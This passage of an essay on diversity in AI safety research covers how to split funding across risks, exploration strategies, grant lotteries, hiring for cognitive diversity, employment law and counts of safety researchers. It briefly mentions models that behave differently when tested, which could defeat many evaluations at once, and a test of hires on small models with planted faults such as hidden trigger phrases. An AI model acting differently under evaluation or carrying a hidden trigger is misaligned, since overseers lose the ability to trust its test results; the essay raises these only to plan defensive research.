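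Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning rather than experiment, and call them exploratory. The verdicts are also not entirely consistent. In their table, they mark a technique called iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

Rating research areas one at a time can't reveal shared weaknesses. Six of the ten most promising areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities. If models learn to behave differently during tests, many of these evaluations could fail at once. The ranking is also based on very few ratings. The top area had three for importance and four for progress, from specialists who chose which fields to rate and may have favoured their own.

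### Dividing money between risks

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of AI and a 5 per cent chance that someone uses it to cause a pandemic, and that n researchers working on either risk reduce it by a fraction 1 − e^(−n/50). Assigning all 100 available researchers to loss of control leaves a 6.3 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Assigning 67 to loss of control and 33 to pandemics leaves a 5.1 per cent chance. Completely solving loss of control would make other approaches to that problem redundant, but it would leave the risk of a pandemic unchanged.

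Progress on one risk can make it more valuable to reduce another. Removing a 5 per cent risk of extinction raises humanity's chance of survival by 5 percentage points if there are no other risks. If other risks have a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction, removing the same risk raises it by only 2.5 points.

For catastrophes that people survive, the effect can go the other way. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) give an example with two catastrophes that would each halve people's future consumption. If there were only one, preventing it would be worth giving up 33 per cent of consumption, now and later. With the other also on the way, preventing the first is worth 40 per cent, because a further loss hurts people more when they are already poor. But preventing both is worth only 60 per cent, rather than 80. If each costs 35 per cent to prevent, the best policy is to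 prevent one and endure the other, although preventing either passes a cost-benefit test when considered separately.

AI safety budgets are tiny compared with the world economy, so society can afford to work on several AI risks at once. The effect of background risk still applies, because it depends on the size of the catastrophes, not the cost of the research. A funder therefore can't work out the value of preventing one AI catastrophe without considering the others.

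MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of 272 experts whose forecasts were much more pessimistic than those of other panels. They gave each of 24 AI risks a more than 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. If each risk had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 per cent, and eliminating one risk would reduce it only to 69 per cent. But AI risks aren't independent, so work on a common cause, such as competition between companies, could reduce several at once.

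People who work on existential risk disagree about how to divide the money. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on the subject. Seventy-three per cent wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. That result came almost entirely from those who thought AI able to do most jobs would probably not arrive until after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more.

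The survey is weak evidence about what the whole field thinks. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared similar views and had promoted memos about human takeover beforehand. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The question was also ambiguous, because respondents could ask for more spending on everything without saying what to cut.

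### Why a philanthropist would diversify

Investors diversify mainly to make their returns less variable, since losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. Karnofsky argued in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that this reason doesn't apply to philanthropists, because a foundation whose grants achieve nothing suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy. If one programme would certainly save 100 lives and another had an even chance of saving 250 or none, a foundation that wants to save the most lives should choose the gamble. In the example with A and B, splitting is worthwhile because A becomes crowded, not because splitting reduces risk.

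Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, roughly estimated that once a cause such as AI risk receives tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money might do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten causes, and a given sum does five units of good in the best and one unit in any of the others. Ten times that sum would do 10 units of good in the best cause alone, but 14 if the funder spread it evenly. If returns diminish at this rate at every scale, the best plan is to give about 53 per cent to the best cause and 5 per cent to each of the others, which does 15.7 units. Giving everything to one cause beats an even spread only if that cause does more than nine times as much good with the same sum as each of the others.

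This is part of the case for what Karnofsky called worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind several sets of debatable beliefs about how to do good. Another part is that if people with different values had to make rules before knowing who would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money should spend some of it on everyone's priorities. Working in several areas also builds staff and knowledge the funder can use if it changes its mind.

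Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes the current policy, which recognises four worldviews concerning global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the interests of animals as well as people. The main argument for the policy is that some values have no common scale, so nobody can show on neutral grounds that one worldview is better than the others. Coefficient Giving accepts that this approach will not maximise its impact by any single standard. It has no precise formula for dividing the money. It thinks small donors can reasonably concentrate on one area.

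*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) suggests that if worldview diversification is meant to approximate maximizing expected value, funders should try to calculate expected value more directly. They would estimate the relative value of projects in different areas, then move money until the last dollar spent in each area did the same amount of good. This would be better if the estimates were reliable, but Karnofsky thought most of the numbers in such a calculation would be poorly grounded.

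The argument from values has some force when funders choose between AI risks, because people may reasonably disagree about how a small chance of extinction compares with a larger chance of lasting dictatorship. It has much less force when funders choose between two ways of detecting deception, since people with quite different values can agree on whether a detector works. That choice depends on how likely each approach is to succeed, how crowded it is and what funders can learn by trying it.

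### Learning by trying

Funders can reallocate their money as results come in. The standard model of this choice is the two-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing how often each pays out. The gambler can exploit the machine that currently looks better or explore the other to learn more about it.

The mathematician John Gittins found the best strategy for a version of this problem in which later winnings count for less. The gambler gives each machine a score, now called its Gittins index, and plays the machine with the highest score. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the index by comparing each uncertain option with an equally attractive certain one. *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces some of the original scores for a gambler who values each round's winnings at 75 per cent of the previous round's. A machine with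 one win and one loss scores 0.62, while one with three wins and three losses scores 0.56. Both have paid out half the time, but the first scores higher because the gambler has more to learn about it.

That knowledge is worth more when there are more future rounds. Russo (2019) proved in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* that, for very patient gamblers, the Gittins index comes close to a high percentile of what they think a machine might pay. If they value each round at 99 per cent of the previous one, the index is roughly the 99th percentile. Suppose a funder's estimate for A is 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and for B it is 40 with a standard deviation of 15. The 99th percentiles are about 62 and 75, so a patient funder should try B. A funder with time for only one more grant should compare the averages and choose A.

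Short timelines and slow feedback therefore both favour exploitation. Suppose researchers face one new problem a year, and approach A solves half of them. Approach B has a 30 per cent chance of solving 90 per cent of them and a 70 per cent chance of solving only 10 per cent. Trying B for a year lowers the expected number of solutions by 0.16 (from 0.50 to 0.34). If that year shows how good B is, researchers can then use the better approach, which yields 0.12 more expected solutions a year than always using A. The trial is worthwhile if at least two years remain after it. If it takes two years to learn how good B is, at least three more must remain.

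A small trial can be worthwhile even when time is short. If a tenth of the budget were enough to find out how good B is, the trial would reduce expected solutions by only 0.016 and make up that loss within a year. A trial this small isn't possible if B needs 20 people before it produces any results.

Short timelines don't reduce the benefit of funding A and B at the same time. In the original example, splitting the researchers between them raises the chance of success from 52 to 59 per cent even if nobody learns anything along the way. But both approaches have to be ready in time, and a method that takes four years to develop won't help if it's needed in three.

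Irreversible outcomes change the problem more fundamentally. A gambler who picks the wrong machine loses one round and can play again, but people might get no second chance after losing control of a powerful AI system. This is a strong reason to compare safety methods before anyone relies on them. That comparison is more like Pandora's box, another problem that Scully and Terenin describe, in which someone pays to open boxes and can keep the contents of only one. Opening a disappointing box loses them only the fee.

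In their example, someone already has a box worth 10 and can open two more for 1 each. The first has an even chance of containing 14 or nothing. The second has a one in five chance of containing 18 and is otherwise empty. The first has the higher average and would be the better choice if the person could open only one. But since they can open both, it is better to start with the second and open the first only if the second is empty. This gives an expected 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the other order. Each box's Gittins index is the value in hand at which opening it would no longer be worth the cost. The index is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second.

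Similarly, a funder looking for a safety method before a deadline may do well to test an unlikely but powerful idea early, while there is still time to return to a safer choice. The analogy assumes that opening a box reveals exactly what it contains, but a safety method may pass every test and still fail on a more capable system. The index is also not guaranteed to give the best choice if new options can appear in arbitrary ways, as new approaches do in research.

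### Choosing by lottery

Some funders let chance decide which of several good proposals to fund. Random selection can counteract reviewers' preference for familiar work, according to *Funding Science by Lottery* (2015), a summary of a paper by the philosopher Shahar Avin. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) describes three programmes that use lotteries to encourage novel research: New Zealand's Explorer Grants and Seed Projects, and the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" scheme. Krakovna suggested keeping AI safety research diverse by holding a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check.

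Suppose 60 proposals pass the check, 40 using a popular approach and 20 using others. If the reviewers slightly prefer the popular approach, all 15 grants may go to it. A random draw would give the other approaches five grants on average. Safety proposals are hard for researchers to judge, which makes a random draw more attractive, because a funder loses little by ignoring rankings that are close to guesswork.

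A lottery can't correct bias against proposals that reviewers reject before the draw. Critics say almost all the bias enters at this screening stage. The philosopher Jamie Shaw answers that funders could skip screening altogether, or enter every proposal but give some a better chance than others. Skipping screening would be risky in AI safety, where some projects could do harm, but a funder could exclude dangerous proposals and enter the rest.

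Lotteries may save reviewers' time without saving much of the applicants'. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* cites an estimate that a grant application takes about 200 hours to write, and calculates that researchers spend far more time in total writing applications than reviewing them. A lottery with a two-page form would therefore save much more time than one that still required a full proposal. Most of the evidence that lotteries lead to better research comes from models, which Avin's *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018) calls fairly abstract.

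A lottery can pick only from submitted proposals, so a funder who knows which approach is missing would do better to commission work on it.

### Backing a few large projects

The opposite strategy is to find the best people or approaches and give them as much money as they can use. This makes sense if a few projects are far better than the rest, if start-up costs are high, or if good researchers are scarcer than money. Attendees at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, rather than funding, was holding AI safety back.

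Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest philanthropic funder, has moved in this direction. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest ever AI safety grant was $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 funding call in which it planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, or about $1.9 million each.

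A shortage of staff may partly explain these large grants. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and investigating one $160 million grant takes much less time than investigating 80 grants of $2 million. If small grants would do more good per dollar, hiring more grantmakers could be a better use of money than making grants larger.

Coefficient Giving also continues to explore. Project Tailwind is its programme to find and fund founders of new AI safety organisations. One of its teams is planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. In *Going Bigger*, its separate programme on effective giving and careers accepts that extra money may do less in mature organisations than it did early on, but plans to expand them anyway. The programme also planned two to four open calls for proposals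 in 2026. Its previous call drew about 40 applications, led to 11 grants and brought in organisations it wouldn't otherwise have found.

Coefficient Giving has also broadened its spending across risks. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes its $10–30 million call for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Outside AI, it raised its 2026 commitment to the global health charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a forum post, GiveWell lowered its funding bar in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient Giving halved its own. These lower bars reflect diminishing returns, since funders with more money have to accept projects that do less good per dollar.

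### One dominant funder

When one funder pays for most of a field, it can coordinate work in ways that separate donors can't. It can see where the gaps are, pay 20 people to start a new approach together and stop two teams from needlessly duplicating each other's work. But it also decides which approaches survive. Suppose the only funder has a 60 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good but unusual proposal. If there were four funders, each with the same chance of error and judging independently, all four would reject it only 13 per cent of the time.

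Having more funders also makes it easier for harmful projects to get money. If each of four funders has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a dangerous experiment, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will. Separate funders are therefore most useful for judging projects that would merely waste money if they failed. For dangerous projects, funders should share their concerns before anyone makes a grant.

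Four foundations that rely on the same advisers may make the same mistakes and so provide little more diversity than one. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer. This makes it less dependent on one fortune, but the new donors don't add independent opinions if its staff still choose the grants. Speeding up its decisions may have increased variety within the organisation, because a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An unusual proposal is then more likely to be funded if it reaches a sympathetic grantmaker, but fewer people will have checked it for mistakes.

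Smaller donors should take the dominant funder's choices into account. In the example with A and B, suppose the dominant funder already pays 70 people to work on A, and a group of smaller donors can pay another 30. Those 30 would raise the chance of success by 6.7 percentage points if they also worked on A, but by 13.5 if they worked on B, even though B is only half as likely to be sound.

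## Hiring for cognitive diversity

A funder can commission work on a missing approach, but an employer has to choose between people. In the search models, a new member is valuable if they can make progress where the rest of the group is stuck. A CV doesn't show this ability, and Page concedes that recruiters can't look at someone and see their heuristics. Employers therefore rely on proxies such as degree subject and ethnicity, most of which are only loosely related to that ability.

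### Three meanings of difference

Dawson (2011), in *Measurement of Work Group Diversity*, observes that research on diverse teams multiplied while few people defined what they were measuring. An exception is a 2007 paper by David Harrison and Katherine Klein, which distinguishes three kinds of difference:

- Separation is the distance between members' positions on a scale, such as an opinion. It is greatest when half the group is at each extreme.
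- Variety is the spread of members over categories, such as professions. It is greatest when everyone is in a different one.
- Disparity is inequality in something people value, such as pay or power. It is greatest when one person has all of it.

The table describes an imaginary team of five interpretability researchers.

| Researcher | Confidence that interpretability will work (1–7) | Training | Share of computing budget |
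|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Machine learning | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | Machine learning | 10% |
| 3 | 4 | Machine learning | 10% |
| 4 | 6 | Physics | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | Neuroscience | 10% |

Researchers usually measure separation by the standard deviation, which is 1.8 for the team's confidence ratings, out of a possible 2.9. They mostly measure variety by Blau's index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares in each category. The team's index is 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.56, and five different disciplines would give 0.8. Disparity is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 1 for the computing budget, out of a possible 2. Dividing the budget equally would reduce disparity to zero but wouldn't change how anyone on the team thinks.

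The search models are about variety, because a member helps by having a method nobody else has. The diversity prediction theorem uses the variance of forecasts, which is separation squared. Neither includes disparity, although it may still affect how a group works, because people may hesitate to contradict the colleague who controls the computers.

Blau's index treats all categories as equally different, so a statistician adds as much variety to this team as a lawyer. Steel and colleagues suggest that a measure of diversity can also account for how similar the categories are. They also object that Harrison and Klein use variety for categories and the other two concepts for scales, since the same attribute can be measured either way. Income, for example, can be recorded as an exact sum or a band.

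### Measuring how people think

Employers can easily check a candidate's discipline and work history, and teams with more varied degree subjects and job functions perform very slightly better on average. But people with different degrees may have since learned the same methods. Page warns that if a company's African American engineers all came from Berkeley and the same summer internship, its staff might think alike despite looking different.

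Thinking-style questionnaires measure how people describe their own thinking. Their reliability varies, and it is worst when they sort people into types. In a 1993 review of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, David Pittenger reported that as many as half of people get a different type when they retake it after five weeks. The best evidence of a link with performance is the study of 98 teams, in which teams with moderate variety in cognitive style had the highest collective intelligence. But those participants weren't applying for a job, and an applicant who knows that the employer wants unconventional thinkers can claim to be one.

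Personality questionnaires are more reliable. Scores on the five main traits typically correlate at about 0.8 when people retake a test a few weeks later. But these questionnaires measure traits rather than problem-solving methods, and variety in traits can do harm. Teams whose members differ more in conscientiousness tend to perform worse.

A task-based measure is closer to the models. The employer gives applicants problems that the current team has tried, and counts how many they solve that the team missed. Page describes a simpler version, in which a consulting company asks applicants to estimate annual sales of a product such as size C batteries. Competent applicants add up the demand from different kinds of customer. Those who divide the country into regions are less likely to get the job than those who think of households with boys, who use a lot of batteries. But the company wouldn't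 want everyone to think of boys, so once it has people who do, an applicant who thinks of campers may be more useful.

The reliability of a task-based measure depends on how many problems the employer uses, and on whether someone who fills the team's gaps on one set would also do so on the next. If the problems are like Hong and Page's random rings, success will mostly be luck. Teaming up language models that fail on different multiple-choice questions produces a small gain, which is some evidence that the measure is linked to performance, but answering such questions is very different from doing research.

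For problems nobody has solved, an employer can ask the team and the applicant to write separate plans of attack. Assessors who don't know who wrote each plan then list the distinct approaches. If the team proposes 15 approaches and the applicant proposes six, four of which are also on the team's list, the applicant adds two. Assessors may disagree about whether two plans use the same approach, so two of them can make separate lists to check reliability. Low overlap has no established link with performance, and an applicant can achieve it by proposing bad ideas. Someone still has to judge whether the new approaches might work, which is difficult in AI safety.

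### How well demographic differences predict approach

People's backgrounds affect what they know and notice. Page expects this to matter most in public policy, where life experience often shapes how people see an issue, and less directly in scientific and technical work. Someone who grew up speaking Yoruba may find failures in a chatbot that its developers would never come across. But an employer who needs that knowledge can test for it, and a Yoruba speaker from another background could also pass the test.

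For general ways of thinking, the link is weak. Janet Hyde's 2005 review of 46 meta-analyses found that 78 per cent of psychological gender differences were no larger than about 0.35 standard deviations. With a gap of 0.35, the average squared difference between a man and a woman is only about 6 per cent larger than between two people of the same gender. An employer who picked a woman to get a different thinking style would therefore do little better than one who picked at random.

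Broad ethnic categories also group together people with little in common. Page gives the example of a recent immigrant from Nairobi, the grandson of a Mississippi sharecropper and the daughter of an Illinois dentist, who all count as African American. Age may be an underrated attribute. Page notes that the US Army is diverse at every rank but officers of the same rank tend to be similar in age, and cites evidence that people who join an organisation together think alike.

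### Whether mixed groups conform less

Demographic diversity might also help groups whose members all know the same things and think the same way. Rubin's *Should we use idealized models in policymaking?* describes a 2022 simulation by Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel as a counterexample to the view that it can't. A simulation can exclude hidden differences in how people think, which an experiment can never fully do.

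Fazelpour and Steel adapted Zollman's model of researchers testing two options. They divided the researchers into two equally competent social groups and had each researcher give less weight to results from the other group. At a weight of 0.5, 1,000 trials by an outsider count as 500. Communities with almost no trust between the groups did worst, and those with complete trust did second worst. Moderate distrust helped most when everyone saw everyone's results, because it kept a run of bad luck from misleading the whole community at once.

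A second simulation modeled researchers who felt pressure to choose what others in their own social group were choosing. Mixed communities did better than uniform ones when the pressure was slight, because more people acted on their private doubts, but split along social lines and did worse when it was strong.

Several experiments with people support the same conclusion. In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people with business or finance training in Southeast Asia and North America to about 30 small stock markets. Some markets contained only traders of the local majority ethnicity, and others had at least one minority trader. Participants saw one another beforehand but traded anonymously, and they had all the information they needed to work out what the stocks were worth. Prices matched true values 58 per cent better in the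 mixed markets. Traders in the uniform markets were more likely to accept inflated offers, and their errors were more correlated.

Varma (2014), in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, objects that the experiment had no markets made up only of minority traders, so the mixed markets might have done better because their minority traders were unusually able rather than because of the mix. Levine and colleagues tested everyone's pricing before trading began and found no difference between the two kinds of market, which weakens this objection without removing it. More broadly, findings from experimental markets have a poor record of replication. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, retested 14 significant findings on topics such as emotion and gender, and only three held up. The ethnic diversity result needs a similar test.

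Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues measured conformity more directly in *Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity*. They put White participants in groups of four with three actors who recommended clearly inferior college applicants. Participants were less likely to go along with the actors when the group was racially mixed. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, found that racially mixed mock juries exchanged a wider range of information than all-White ones, partly because their White members cited more facts and made fewer errors. The defendant in that trial was Black, so race may have mattered more than it would in a discussion of neural networks.

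The social difference doesn't have to be demographic. In a 2009 experiment by Katherine Phillips and colleagues, three members of a fraternity or sorority discussed a murder mystery before a fourth person joined them. Groups identified the culprit more often when the newcomer came from a different house, but felt less confident and thought the discussion had gone less well. A security engineer who joins a team of interpretability researchers might have the same effect, whatever the engineer's ethnicity. An employer who asks the team whether the new hire is working out may get a misleadingly negative answer.

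This argument is more plausible for research than the claim that ethnicity or gender predicts method, but it provides little reason to hire by demographic group. Researchers can reduce excessive trust without doing so, by repeating one another's experiments or writing down their opinions before a discussion. The distrust in the first simulation is also unjustified, since both groups produce equally good results. In a real team of nine men and one woman, the men might discount the woman's work, which would be unfair to her even if the team benefited.

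### Stereotypes and the burden on recruits

Vanderbilt University's *Prompting people to listen to each other reduces inequality* (2018) reports earlier findings that groups dismiss the opinions of minority members more often and are less likely to adopt their ideas. It also describes new research by Bianca Manago and colleagues, in which a small change in how a group task was presented reduced this inequality and improved the group's work.

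Hiring people for their group's supposed way of thinking could make things worse. Page argues that stereotypes can become self-fulfilling, because people have less reason to learn skills that nobody expects of them. Someone who is the only member of their group on a team may also feel obliged to represent that group and lose track of the problem. A recruit expected to supply "the African perspective" has to do so on top of their actual job, and colleagues may be disappointed if the recruit agrees with them. Cognitive labels can have similar effects. If a team hires a security engineer as its official sceptic, colleagues may treat the engineer's objections as part of the role, much as they do with a devil's advocate.

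Some policies also backfire. Rubin points out that grants for demographically diverse teams can draw people into collaborations where they are treated unequally, and then drive them out of the field. Hiring targets can backfire if only some employers adopt them. Suppose women make up 20 per cent of applicants across a field, and some companies set that share as their hiring target. Women will prefer to apply to those companies, and may come to make up 40 per cent of applicants there. If such a company fills ten posts from 100 applicants, it will hire two of the 40 women (5 per cent) and eight of the 60 men (13 per cent).

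None of these objections affects the case for fair recruitment. A woman who thinks like her male colleagues has the same claim to fair consideration as one who doesn't. Wider recruitment can also raise the ability of the people hired. Suppose an employer doubles its applicants from ten to twenty by reaching equally good people it used to overlook. If quality follows a bell curve, the best applicant will on average be about a third of a standard deviation stronger, even if all twenty think alike.

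### Choosing a sixth team member

Suppose the five researchers in the table can hire one more person. One candidate is a strong interpretability researcher trained in machine learning. The other is a security engineer who knows less about neural networks but has spent years breaking into systems that their designers thought were safe. Hiring the engineer would raise the team's variety in training from 0.56 to 0.67, and hiring the researcher would lower it to 0.50. These figures don't measure whether the engineer's different training would help the team.

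To estimate each candidate's marginal contribution, meaning how much better the team would do with them than without them, the team could prepare 30 small models with known faults, such as a hidden phrase that triggers bad behaviour. The team tries to find the faults first, and each candidate then tries alone. The results might look like this:

| | Faults found alone | Also found by the team (out of 18) | Missed by the team (out of 12) |
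|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Security engineer | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Working alone, the researcher does much better than the engineer, but would raise the team's total only from 18 to 19, while the engineer would raise it to 22. The team should also search again for the 12 faults it missed. If it finds two of them, some of the candidates' apparent contribution came only from extra time.

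Which candidate to hire depends on what they would work on. Suppose either could attempt 40 problems a year. The researcher would solve about 20 new ones. The engineer, working only on problems where the others are stuck, would solve about 13. The engineer is the better choice only if solving one of those problems is worth at least 1.5 times as much as solving a new one. If the team would otherwise solve 60 problems a year and spends a tenth of its time teaching the engineer, it would solve about six fewer, and each problem the engineer solves in the first year would have to be worth almost twice as much as a new one.

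Much of this is guesswork. Finding four faults out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 10 to 65 per cent, so the engineer might solve as few as four stuck problems a year or as many as 26. If two equally good candidates had five such successes between them, there would be a 37.5 per cent chance that one of them had at least four. More test problems would narrow the range, but they wouldn't show whether planted faults resemble the ones that arise in training, how much more a stuck problem is worth, or how long the advantage lasts. After a year the engineer may have adopted the team's habits, or the team may have learned the engineer's methods.

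A short contract would replace some of these guesses with evidence. Page compares consultants to the visiting committees that review university departments. Committee members are probably no more capable than the people they advise, but they can still suggest improvements because they think differently. The engineer could spend six weeks on problems the team is actually stuck on, and the team could still hire the researcher.

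Page also gives an example of this reasoning going wrong. In the 1984 basketball draft, the Portland Trail Blazers already had good players in other positions and wanted a centre, so they chose Sam Bowie over Michael Jordan. When one candidate is far more able, hiring that person may be better than filling a gap.

### What the law allows

Employers in the United States, Britain and the European Union can generally legally prefer a security engineer for their skills over a candidate who is stronger overall. They can't normally prefer a weaker candidate because of race or sex, even if they believe diverse teams solve problems better.

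In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by employers with at least 15 staff. Another federal law, Section 1981, bars racial discrimination in contracts whatever the employer's size. It can also apply to funders, as when a federal appeals court in 2024 blocked a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. *What to Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* (2025), a guide from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, says the law also protects applicants, interns and people on training programmes. In announcing the guide, the EEOC and the Justice Department rejected the defence that a preference based on race or sex serves a business interest in diversity. The EEOC describes the guidance as non-binding, but it is based on the statute and on court rulings. Title VII has a narrow exception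 for jobs that truly require someone of a particular sex, religion or national origin. *EEOC Issues Guidance on Unlawful Workplace DEI Programs*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that this exception never covers race or colour.

The limits tightened in 2026, when the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that two Supreme Court decisions permitting some voluntary plans, *Weber* and *Johnson*, still stand. Those cases concerned plans to correct imbalances in jobs that had long excluded certain groups, so they don't support hiring by race or sex to improve problem-solving. Snell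 & Wilmer's *The U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* says that the Court may revisit both decisions, and that state and local laws may support or require some diversity measures.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 lets employers encourage applications from underrepresented groups and offer them training or mentoring, if this is proportionate. When two candidates are equally qualified, an employer may choose the one from an underrepresented or disadvantaged group, but may not have a policy of always doing so. Cheshire Police lost a tribunal case in 2019 after treating 127 applicants who had passed its interviews as equally qualified and then favouring some of them for their protected characteristics.

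EU law is similar, although the details vary between member states. The Court of Justice has allowed public employers to prefer an equally qualified woman where women are underrepresented, if they consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave academic posts to adequately qualified women over better-qualified men. A 2022 directive set large listed companies a target of 40 per cent of non-executive directors, or 33 per cent of all directors, from the underrepresented sex by 30 June 2026. It covers boards rather than research staff, and its preference, too, applies only between equally qualified candidates.

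Tests of how people think carry legal risks. A test that screens out one group more than others may be unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The EEOC is stepping back from enforcing this rule, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), but applicants can still sue. In Britain, the Government Legal Service refused to let an applicant with Asperger's syndrome give short written answers instead of taking a multiple-choice test of judgement. She won her case, and the decision was upheld on appeal in 2017.

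## How varied AI safety research is, and attempts to widen it

Premise 1 of the argument for widening AI safety is that the field's researchers frame and approach problems in similar ways. The available data cover the number of researchers, their topics, their co-authors and their beliefs. These data test the premise only indirectly, because none of them come from giving researchers the same problem and comparing their approaches.

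### Counting people

In September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations known for AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research at nearly 70 organisations, and 500 worked on policy, forecasting and advocacy at 45. The number of technical researchers had been growing by just over 20 per cent a year, so there are probably more than 700 now.

These figures are rough estimates, based mostly on organisations' websites. They leave out many Chinese groups and people who work on safety without calling it that, especially in universities. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 people, but one of its members put the number at about 18. Other entries are too high. Apart Research is listed twice, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, although perhaps only a quarter of its work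 concerns risks from advanced AI.

The definition of a safety researcher matters more than these errors. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey of the field by Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" (repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its behaviour). Most of them work on the teams that turn a company's raw model into a usable product. The count of 600 technical researchers includes only 40 people at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. If everyone who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests counts as a safety researcher, the technical field is nearly twice as large and much more concentrated on one method.

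### Approaches and risks

The Arb review sorts about 800 papers and posts, mostly from the year to November 2025, into research agendas. Shallow Review's *Methodology* explains that work can form an agenda because it shares methods, aims, or leaders and collaborators. Adding up the outputs listed under each agenda gives this picture:

| Kind of work | Agendas | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
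| Shaping and controlling behaviour without looking inside the model | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs, and whose values to follow | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

How varied the field looks depends on whether one counts agendas or kinds of work. Blau's index, the measure of variety that employers can apply to a team's training, is 0.98 across the 74 agendas, equivalent to 42 equally active agendas. Across the seven kinds of work it is 0.78, equivalent to between four and five equally active kinds. The count of agendas is the better guide if agendas of the same kind can fail for different reasons. But if one property of neural networks would defeat all 14 interpretability agendas, they provide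 little more protection than one.

Counting outputs also favours quick work. The review lists 57 outputs for attacking current models to see what they do, and only 10 for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agency are. A theorist may spend a year on one paper, so researchers are probably spread more evenly across the field than outputs are. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and some entries contained mistakes. The company AE Studio complained that the review gave its three outputs invented titles and listed a critique beside them that didn't exist.

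Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts the same agendas by the problem they might help solve. Twenty-four address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist being shut down or changed. The smaller number may reflect a gap in the research, or the second problem may need fewer approaches or be harder to make progress on.

None of these sources shows how the field divides its effort between risks. The review's stated scope excludes misuse and policy, although it lists some work on misuse, such as tests for dangerous knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. The September 2025 count sorts technical organisations by method. The only one it labels by a risk of permanent domination has two staff and studies "lock-in", where AI helps to make a bad state of society permanent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI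 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists topics that people should study, from evaluating whole systems to assessing the risk of losing control, but doesn't show how many people are studying them. A funder who wants to move money from one AI risk to another would first have to count how many people work on each.

### Background and approach

There is even less information about researchers' disciplines. Among alignment researchers who answered a 2024 AE Studio survey, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, or five to one among those with less than six months' experience. This shows that the field lacks demographic diversity, but gender is a poor guide to how someone solves problems.

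Researchers' disciplines can also be a misleading measure of how varied the field is. Five graduates of the same machine learning course might work on debate between AIs, interpretability, removing dangerous knowledge from models, monitoring models' written reasoning, and proofs of safety. Their approaches would differ despite their similar training, though they might still share assumptions that limit all five projects. If a physicist, a neuroscientist, a biologist, an economist and a philosopher all joined interpretability teams, they would be working on a single approach, but they might notice different things in the same data.

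### Links with AI ethics

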